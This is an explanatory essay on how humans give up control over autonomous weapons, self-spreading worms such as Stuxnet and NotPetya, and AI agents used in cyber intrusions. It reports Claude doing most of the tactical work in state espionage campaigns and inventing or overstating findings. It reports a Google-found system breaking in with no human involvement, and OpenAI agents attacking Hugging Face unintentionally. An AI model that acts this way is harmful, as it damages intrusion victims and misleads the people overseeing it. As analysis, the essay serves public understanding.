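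Terminal guidance may also spare bystanders. A drone that loses its pilot can come down anywhere with its explosives, whereas one that holds its lock usually comes down near the target someone chose. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, and a drone with terminal guidance lets a person see the target much later than a shell does. The remote pilot added a check that gunners never had, and terminal guidance removes only the last part of it.

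This is a strong argument for letting software finish an attack on a tank that a pilot has just identified, but a much weaker one for letting software choose the tank, because nobody has looked at that target. Recognition software also has trouble with camouflage and fast-moving targets, and it needs constant new data because the enemy changes its disguises. Software that an army tested thoroughly in the spring might be less accurate by the autumn.

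Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called for binding rules to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to limit the rest. In *Autonomous weapons*, a statement of 18 November 2026, it urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control". A weapon aimed at people has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and soldiers who are fighting from those who are wounded or surrendering, while an anti-radar weapon has to recognise only one kind of signal.

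Autonomy could also let the same number of people carry out many more strikes at once. If an FPV strike takes four people, 400 people can carry out 100 strikes at once. If one person can launch and supervise ten drones, the same 400 can carry out 4,000. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, has good reason to want this. But an army or a militia that wanted to attack civilians would also need far fewer people to agree to take part.

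### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, has never required a human in the loop, though it is often thought to. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

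The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. If a human selects it, the weapon is "semi-autonomous", which the Congressional Research Service equates with having a human in the loop. A drone that loses contact and finishes an attack on its pilot's target therefore still counts as semi-autonomous, although nobody can intervene. The 2012 text explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing a new target after losing contact, but allowed it to attack one that an operator had already selected.

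On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. Before any revision appeared, CSIS argued that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but Congress has not written the directive's rules into law.

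Britain uses similarly flexible language. Its 2022 defence AI policy required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and said Britain did not intend to develop fully autonomous ones.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked them to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". That includes fully autonomous weapons, which American policy permits. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt other terms but refused to allow the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

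Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might also prove critical. But he objected that current frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. He also pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening both to label Anthropic a security risk and to use emergency powers to obtain its technology.

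The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The day after that, the United States attacked Iran while Claude was still part of Maven. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and began to cancel its contracts. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the designation letter applied only to work on Pentagon contracts and left most customers unaffected.

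The government based its case on authority. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Who should decide is a separate question from Amodei's point about reliability, since the Pentagon can be entitled to make the decision and still be wrong about what the models can do.

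Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

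The Congressional Research Service notes that, as of April, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute was about permission to do so later. It also concerned a supplier's power to withhold its cooperation, a check that armed forces don't control. If the September ruling stands, a company can still refuse, but it risks losing its military business, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that agrees.

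### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked the mandate.

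The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a protocol or were open to negotiating one.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The decision is some progress because the experts must now produce a text, but the same states will be able to block a binding version in 2028.

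Which drones a treaty covers will also depend on how the experts define an autonomous weapon. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty with that definition would cover a drone that finds its own targets, but probably not one that finishes an attack after losing contact with the pilot who chose the target.

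## Computer worms: attacks that spread without their authors

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, can keep spreading for years after its author has lost control of it. Nobody approves each break-in, and often nobody can call the copies back. Worms worked this way decades before anyone used AI to attack computers. They follow fixed rules, so their authors have to decide whom to attack and when to stop before releasing them.

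Human intruders used to make those decisions as they went along. In 1986 and 1987 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, watched an intruder in West Germany try to break into about 450 computers over ten months. The intruder got into more than 30, searched each one for words such as "nuclear", and moved on if he found nothing of interest. He chose his victims, he could stop whenever he liked, and his typing speed limited how many computers he could attack.

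### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he wrote a worm to show how poor the Internet's security was. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted the program to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy, and normally didn't add another if it did. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He counted on shutdowns to remove the extra copies, because shutting down a computer killed the worm and people typically did this every week or two.

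Once the worm had reached every computer it could, each copy would produce another for every seven checks it made. If computers were restarted weekly, the number of copies would stay level only if each copy made no more than seven checks a week, or one a day. At one check every ten minutes, a copy would produce about 20 more in a day, and each new copy would do the same.

Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 and soon realised it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) put the size of the Internet at the time at 60,000 computers. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* reports that the worm reached thousands of them and disrupted connections for many days. The Second Circuit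 cites estimates that dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

An intruder working by hand would have noticed that a computer was barely responding and stopped, if only to stay hidden. Morris also wanted to stay hidden, but he had coded that aim into the worm as a ratio, one in seven, which he could not change after releasing it.

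### Stuxnet, found in 2010

The makers of Stuxnet took much more care. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged making it. It was designed to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. The control computers there had no Internet connection, so the worm had to get in another way, such as on a USB stick, and then work without instructions.

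Stuxnet's makers limited both its payload, the part of the program that did the damage, and its spread. The payload stayed inactive unless it found a particular type of Siemens industrial controller connected to the kind of equipment that Natanz used, running at speeds suited to enrichment. An infected USB stick could pass the worm to at most three computers, and every copy was programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cyber security, said in 2012 that the program felt as if Washington lawyers had supervised its writing.

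The restraints on the payload seem to have worked. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and there is no confirmed case of it breaking equipment anywhere else. The restraints on its spread were much less effective. By the end of September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, around 60% of them in Iran. The American oil company Chevron later said it had also found the worm on its network.

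A limit of three computers per stick does not cap the total number of infections, because each of those computers can infect a new stick. If every computer infects one more stick, the first round adds 3 infections, the second 9, the third 27 and the tenth 59,049. Stuxnet also spread over local networks, where the limit did not apply.

Accounts differ on whether this was a mistake. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials blamed a programming error for the worm's escape from Natanz, and that some of them suspected the Israelis of introducing it. But Symantec later found an older version that could spread only through project files for the Siemens software. The makers had therefore loosened their original restraint, perhaps because the older version was not reaching enough of its targets. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, concluded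 that they had knowingly accepted a higher risk of discovery. They probably intended the worm to spread further than the old version, but not to 155 countries.

A human intruder on Chevron's network would have realized he was in the wrong place and left. Stuxnet had a rule for when to leave equipment alone, but no rule for leaving a computer unrelated to Natanz. Its spread also exposed it to discovery in June 2010, when a security firm in Belarus investigated a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. According to Sanger, President Obama asked his advisers whether to end the operation and decided to continue. Even if he had ended it, the makers could have sent new instructions only to copies they could reach, and copies on isolated computers would have kept spreading until the expiry date.

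### NotPetya, 2017

On 27 June 2017, a program now called NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. The attackers had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program many firms used to file Ukrainian taxes, and sent NotPetya out through its update system. It then spread by itself through each firm's network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that one large Ukrainian bank lost its network in 45 seconds, so nobody there had time to stop the attack. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russia's military in February 2018, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020. Russia denies involvement.

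Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a computer in its Odesa office. NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the company's worldwide network, and Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. In Pennsylvania, Heritage Valley Health System's hospitals lost computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, according to the American indictment.

The usual figure for the total damage, $10 billion, is a White House estimate that Tom Bossert, then the president's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. Six large companies (Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser) reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion. The rest covers everyone else, including the Ukrainian victims, and nobody has published a full account of it.

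The attackers could have been more selective. The security company ESET found that they had hidden a back door in M.E.Doc updates from April onwards. It collected the official registration number of each firm using the program, so the attackers could look up which organisations they had reached. An intruder working by hand would have had to decide, at the link between Odesa and Copenhagen, whether to attack the largest company in a NATO country. NotPetya spread to the next computer without anyone making that decision.

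Some security experts think Russia meant to hurt foreign companies, as a warning against doing business in Ukraine. If so, people did make a choice, but they made it once for thousands of organisations they had not examined. The Russian state oil company Rosneft also reported an attack that day, and it is hard to see why Russia would have targeted it deliberately.

NotPetya could not be undone either. It demanded a ransom, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that even the attackers could not have recovered a victim's data, because the code shown on the screen was random and contained no information about the key. Ordinary extortionists can negotiate, or restore the files of a hospital they hit by mistake. WannaCry, a worm that had spread around the world the month before, could at least be stopped. It checked for an unregistered web address, and most copies stopped spreading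 when the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it.

### Who may approve an American operation

If nobody can call a program back, approving its release may be the last decision anyone makes about it. Since Stuxnet, the United States has several times changed who gives that approval.

Other parts of the government have sometimes stopped an operation after reviewing it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American planners proposed freezing Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by attacking the computers of Iraqi banks. According to The New York Times, officials refused because they feared that the damage would spread to banks in the Middle East and Europe. Damage did spread in a 2008 operation, The Washington Post reported. The Pentagon took down a website that militants used and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

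The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret directive of October 2012 known as PPD-20, warned of this kind of effect beyond the intended target. Leaks by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, made it public in 2013. It required the president to approve operations that were "reasonably likely to result in 'significant consequences'", and the head of the department proposing the operation judged whether that was likely. The president also had to approve most operations likely to have effects inside the United States. People often say, incorrectly, that the directive required him to approve every cyberattack.

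The directive also required planners to coordinate with bodies such as the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. They had to weigh the risk of retaliation, harm to the stability of the Internet and the example they would set for other countries. With some exceptions, they also needed the consent of any country where they expected the operation to have effects.

In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, explained in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Drawing on earlier official statements, Chesney (2020) adds in *The Pentagon’s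 General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace* that the delegation focuses on actions that fall short of a use of force, death, destruction or significant economic effects. He points out that nobody outside the government knows how strictly the memorandum defines "time-sensitive".

Congress did not see the memorandum for more than a year. MeriTalk quotes someone who then reviewed it and felt "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". The Biden administration began an interagency review of the memorandum, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, but the memorandum still governed operations in late 2025. That December, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited four unnamed people saying the White House planned to re-examine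 it. The White House has not announced a result. In May 2026, it included offensive cyber operations in its counterterrorism strategy, according to Defense One's *Cyberattacks are now part of US counterterrorism strategy* (2026).

The clearest public change came on 12 August 2026, when the White House issued the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It creates a programme that lets vetted private companies break into the computers of foreign criminal groups and disrupt them on the government's behalf. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. The law firm Wiley stresses in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) that companies still may not attack hackers on their own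 initiative.

| | 2012 directive | 2018 memorandum, as far as is public | August 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose operations | Federal departments and agencies | The military | Vetted companies acting for the government |
| Who approves | The department, or the president if the consequences may be significant | The defence secretary, within limits the president sets | Two officials, after consulting each other |
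| What lies beyond the delegation | Likely death, retaliation, significant damage to property, or serious harm to foreign policy or the economy | Use of force, death, destruction or significant economic effects | Likely death, serious injury, or use of force or armed attack |

The last row has become shorter. An operation likely to do as much economic damage as NotPetya would have needed the president's approval in 2012, and apparently in 2018 too. The 2026 text does not mention economic damage among the outcomes that the two officials may not approve. Such an operation might not count as a use of force either, because the Pentagon's lawyers, according to Ney, ask whether it causes the kind of physical injury or damage that a missile or mine would. But the new programme covers only criminal groups, several departments must check that operations don't conflict, and a classified annex may add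 other limits.

The White House also requires a company to stop at once and report the problem if it discovers that its operation has gone beyond what the officials approved, for example by reaching a computer in the United States. This rule is sensible for a team working by hand, but Morris could not have obeyed it, even though he discovered his mistake quickly. The memorandum's public text does not require companies to use only tools they can recall.

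### Speed against review

Supporters of delegation argue that review takes too long. A way into an enemy's network can disappear when somebody updates the software, and an attack that would disrupt a hostile operation today may be useless next month. Ney said that the Pentagon had to develop, review and approve operations at "warp-speed". Representative Mike Gallagher made the same case in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022), urging President Biden to keep the 2018 memorandum as it was. Grant Schneider, a White House official, said in 2019 that the new process was much quicker and had brought "operational success", according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. Outsiders cannot check whether this is true, because the operations are secret.

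Another argument for the change is consistency. *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) explains it as a way to give the head of US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations, powers comparable to those of other senior commanders. The paper also suggests that fears of escalation might be overblown.

When the old process ended, CyberScoop reported that its supporters valued it because it considered an attack's possible repercussions. A commander knows the target, but a diplomat may know that the server is in an allied country, and a Treasury official may know which banks depend on it. Under delegation, military lawyers still ask what a system is used for and which civilians an attack would affect. But they work for the same department as the people proposing the attack, and fewer outsiders can object.

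The case for speed has become stronger as attacks have become faster. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker's estimate that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. The article calls human review both a safeguard and a "structural disadvantage", and argues that a reviewer who approves everything slows an operation without making it safer. But its main examples concern defence, such as repairing a flaw before an attacker can use it, and it proposes different rules for irreversible actions.

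That distinction matters for worms because delegation makes sense for an operation that a team can watch and stop, but is much harder to justify for a program that spreads by itself. Worm attacks are also often less urgent. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and the NotPetya attackers had access to M.E.Doc for at least ten weeks before they used it to wipe computers. A few days of questions from other departments would have done little harm to either operation. The 2012 directive also had an emergency exception that let the defence secretary act against an imminent or ongoing attack without waiting for the president, provided that significant consequences were unlikely.

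A further problem is that private companies may profit from finding more targets. Jason Kitka, a former Cyber Command official, called the August memorandum "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats", CyberScoop reported. Others doubt that the memorandum will change much. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) expects executives at companies capable of large-scale action to stay out because the legal and operational risks are poorly defined. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* similarly finds that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether it works.

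### Machines against machines, 2016

All sides in these disputes assume that people plan an attack, even if a program carries it out. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the first public demonstration of machines doing both, almost a decade before intruders began using language models to direct attacks. Seven computers competed in Las Vegas for a first prize of $2 million. Each had to defend a set of unfamiliar programs without help from its makers.

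The machines searched the programs for flaws, wrote repairs for their own copies and demonstrated attacks on their rivals' copies. Installing a repair took a program out of service for a while and could slow it down afterwards, which lost the machine points, so it had to assess whether a flaw was dangerous enough to be worth repairing. Unlike Morris, who had settled his worm's choices before he released it, the makers of these machines had settled only the method, which the machines applied to flaws that no competitor knew about beforehand.

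DARPA kept the contest on a closed network and had the programs written for a special operating system, so an attack that worked there would not have worked on ordinary computers. The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. Mayhem then competed in a hacking contest against 14 of the world's best human teams and finished last.

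## Break-ins run by AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which hackers used its commercial AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring it. China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers got into a handful of the organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

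Only that June, Anthropic had investigated attackers who used Claude but directed it throughout. By November 2026, Google had found a system that it believed could carry out a break-in with no human involvement at any stage. Unlike a worm, an AI agent can examine an unfamiliar network and work out what to do next, which used to require a person.

### The decisions GTG-1002 kept

Claude worked on several organisations at once and wrote up what it found in each. Anthropic's report describes five points at which the group's operators made the decision:

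1. They chose the organisation to attack.
2. They read Claude's findings and approved the move from looking around to breaking in.
3. They approved the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network.
4. They authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.
5. They decided which data to take and keep.

According to a shorter summary that Anthropic published at the same time, a person was in the loop at perhaps four to six points per campaign. Between those points, Claude worked for hours without human input.

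Anthropic gives timings for two stretches of the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to steal. Across both stretches, Claude worked for 3 to 10 hours and people worked for 7 to 30 minutes, so human work made up about 4 or 5% of the total time.

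### How Anthropic estimated the 80 to 90%

Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace, number and pattern of the requests that Claude received. At the busiest times, Claude received thousands of requests, several per second, far too fast for a person to type. Claude also read much more data than it wrote. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

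This is good evidence that software was sending most of the requests, but it doesn't give a percentage. Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort" without defining effort, which could mean time, tasks or something else. The two timed examples suggest a smaller human share, at least for those stages. But Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its records would not include any planning or manual work the operators did elsewhere. The estimate is best read as meaning that AI did most of the work.

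Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic writes that the operators therefore had to validate every result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Careful validation is hard to fit into two to ten minutes, so either the operators checked less than Anthropic describes or they did some of their checking where Anthropic could not see it.

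The agents' errors kept people involved, because operators had to read reports they couldn't trust. This safeguard was incidental, and it weakens whenever a more reliable model comes out.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some outside experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated the AI's role and played down the human one. They thought the case showed only that AI speeds up attacks, which they already knew. Only Anthropic had the records. It also sells the model, so it has an interest in looking vigilant and perhaps in making the model look capable, since its report recommends AI for defence.

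The research institute IAPS took the report more seriously. Its paper *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* concludes that people had moved "from operators to supervisors". It considers this a notable step, even though the operation's impact is unknown. It adds that the campaign scaled up attacks on existing weaknesses, such as outdated systems, and did not make good security obsolete. The sceptics were right that the methods were familiar, since Anthropic itself reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on publicly available tools. But their doubt that agents could do most of such an attack is now hard to defend, given what Anthropic and Google found in 2026.

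### What 832 banned accounts show

GTG-1002 was unusual at the time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's use of Claude to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They also scored each account's risk based on who was behind it, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm it caused or could have caused.

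Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% had it help build tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, which requires an attacker to keep adapting to what they find.

GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 of the methods in the catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so its methods alone would not have distinguished it. Guru and colleagues found that it differed in orchestration. Most attackers asked Claude for a piece of the work and then decided themselves what to do with it. GTG-1002 had built software that let Claude go from one stage to the next and make many of the decisions in between.

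The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, according to the study. The 832 accounts were only those whose methods Anthropic knew enough about to classify, so the percentages describe neither all the accounts it banned nor attackers in general.

### The method spreads

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published six months after that study's data end, reports that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. It covers operations by state spies, criminals and political activists that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show that many kinds of attacker had adopted the method, but they do not show what proportion had, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and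 says they are not typical misuse.

One of them was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. Agents did much of the work at every stage, from researching victims to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

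People still chose each target and reviewed what the agents had stolen. When the agents sent deceptive emails, people stepped in mainly to improve their standing instructions. Scheduled jobs renewed the group's access to victims' accounts and copied the victims' files from online storage without any human involvement.

GTG-20006 also used agents to rebuild its malicious software once security companies had learned to recognise it. Defenders had long been able to slow groups down by forcing their programmers to do this work, and using agents let GTG-20006 get around that delay.

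Much smaller groups worked on a similar scale. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters collected credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days.

Less human involvement did not always mean more damage. Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as separate matters, and in several of the most serious cases a person had directed every step. Agents mostly reduced the effort an attack took, so more victims became worth an attacker's time.

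### The attack on French websites

As of September 2026, Google's researchers had not seen a fully autonomous attack outside a laboratory, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026). People were still involved in the fastest case they described that month, in which attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a campaign to steal passwords in under six hours (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

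Two months later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an intrusion run by AI in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), published the same day on the news site CyberScoop, reported that Google's analysts believed no human had been in the loop at any stage. The targets appeared to be mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education.

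Starting from a published security fix, the system decided to attack and attempted a break-in by itself. A fix protects only the computers that have it installed, and attackers can learn from it that the older version has a flaw. Attackers have always tried to use such flaws before everyone updates.

Google learned this from a server that the attackers had left exposed. It held the system, tools for use after a break-in, and data stolen from victims, so the system had been more than an experiment. According to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Some of the AI-written attack programs didn't work, and agents running without restraint left conspicuous traces that defenders could look for.

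Based on comments in the code, Google thinks the attackers spoke Russian. One comment marked where whoever installed the system should enter its access keys, so a person had at least set it up. By James Baker's broad standard, that alone puts a human in the loop. It is harder to tell whether the operator was on the loop or out of it. Like the wreck of a drone, a server can hold evidence of what a system was able to do alone, but it may not show whether the operator was at the screen.

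Whether this was the first such attack depends on what counts as one. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, called it the first example her team had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the attack and breaking in. Anthropic had already described agents that attacked working websites without supervision, though a person had given them the target.

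### Which decisions stayed human

| Decision | GTG-1002 (September 2025) | GTG-20006 (reported September 2026) | The system Google found (reported November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to attack | A person | A person, for each target | Unclear, though the operator seemed to prefer certain French sites |
| Whether to break in | A person, after reading Claude's findings | Agents carried out parts of the break-ins under a person's direction | Software |
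| How far to go inside the network | A person, for stolen passwords and sensitive systems | Agents, under a person's direction | Software, by Google's account |
| What to take or keep | A person | A person reviewed the data, but some copying ran on a schedule | Unclear |

These are three separate groups with different aims, so the table doesn't show one organisation gradually handing more decisions to agents. A spy who wants the plans of a particular drone has to care which company the agents attack, unlike a criminal who will take anything from any website. GTG-20006 may have kept more decisions than the operators of the French attack simply because it cared more about which targets its agents attacked.

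The approvals in the middle of an attack were the easiest to give up. Anthropic found that people in its cases had kept the decisions that mattered most to them, above all whom to attack, how to make money from the results, and what the results were worth. Trading firms and armed forces likewise still have people set goals and limits after software took over individual actions.

The comparison with trading firms and armed forces is limited, though, because attackers do not want oversight for its own sake. They drop an approval step as soon as its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Their mistakes also do them little harm. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of the 21 October fix for two flaws in a common web programming language, and that most of them didn't work. An attacker whose system fails at 990 of 1,000 websites has still broken into ten, while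 a company whose agent sends ten of 1,000 payments to the wrong people has a serious problem. The attacker can therefore take people out of the loop with a model that no careful company would trust to work alone.

So the attackers' choices are good evidence of what agents can do and how little it costs, but not of how supervisors who want to keep control lose it. These attackers wanted their agents to break in, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer without anyone intending it. Investigators are also more likely to catch attackers who use a monitored model or leave a server exposed, so more careful groups may have gone further without anyone noticing.

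### What scarce labour used to prevent

Before agents, someone who wanted to break into fifty organisations needed help. Anthropic names two historical limits on cyber operations, the supply of skilled operators and the supply of working attack programs. IAPS similarly notes that people used to spend hours or days on individual steps, which held back whole campaigns. The limited supply of skilled people protected many organisations that were poorly defended but not worth a week of a specialist's time, though no government or security company had created that limit.

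The timings from GTG-1002 give a rough idea of how many more intrusions one person can run with an AI agent. If supervising an intrusion takes 7 to 30 minutes, one person working eight hours can supervise between 16 and 68 a day. If that person also did Claude's share, at Claude's speed, they would finish at most two or three. These figures leave out time spent choosing targets and checking for invented findings, so the real gain was probably smaller.

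Skilled people are expensive and hard to recruit, and a criminal has to trust them. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI lowers the cost of work that smaller criminal groups might previously have needed a specialist to do. He thinks government-backed groups still have an edge in long, sophisticated operations. Until recently, AI-assisted attacks often needed skilled hackers to guide or correct the model, according to a *Politico* report quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Skill still matters, but a beginner can now get much further before needing an expert. Two of the operators in one Chinese-speaking group, which targeted about fifty organisations, were undergraduates.

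Fatigue limits intruders less when they use agents. The intruder whom Clifford Stoll watched in the 1980s averaged one or two computers a day. He had to sleep, and he could lose interest. The group with the two undergraduates had agents that kept looking for new flaws and collecting information while their owners were away. Tired people also make mistakes, some of which help their victims. Agents make different mistakes, such as leaving the conspicuous traces that Google found.

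*The chance to refuse or inform.* Any accomplice might refuse a job, warn the victim or go to the police. In August 2021 a member of the ransomware gang Conti who was unhappy with his pay published its training manuals. States face the same risk, as Edward Snowden's leaks showed. Human Rights Watch's argument that a dictator has to fear his own troops also applies here, but less strongly, because people who join a criminal gang have already agreed to commit crimes. Nobody can count the attacks that refusals prevented, because those attacks left no victims to report them. This is probably the least certain of the three losses.

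The companies that supply AI models have taken over part of this last role. A hacker who uses Claude instead of a colleague sends every request to a company that can read it, refuse it and tell the authorities. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts this way and warned the organisations affected. The model can also refuse. In a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants for the security forces to act against, although it had helped with much of the rest of the operation.

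This check is designed, and it improves on the old one in one respect, because the supplier sees many attackers at once and can learn from each. But it works only while the attacker depends on the supplier. The activist who attacked European political organisations used only access stolen from Anthropic's customers for a month, so his requests appeared to come from them. The system Google found could also use models running on the attackers' own machines, where no company sees the requests.

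## Coding agents, from approving every command to automatic approval

Programmers have also been giving up approval of their AI agents' actions, although, unlike the hackers of GTG-1002, they can lose their own work if an agent makes a mistake. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic supplies both the model and the software that runs it, so it can count how often users approve, refuse or interrupt the agent's actions. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

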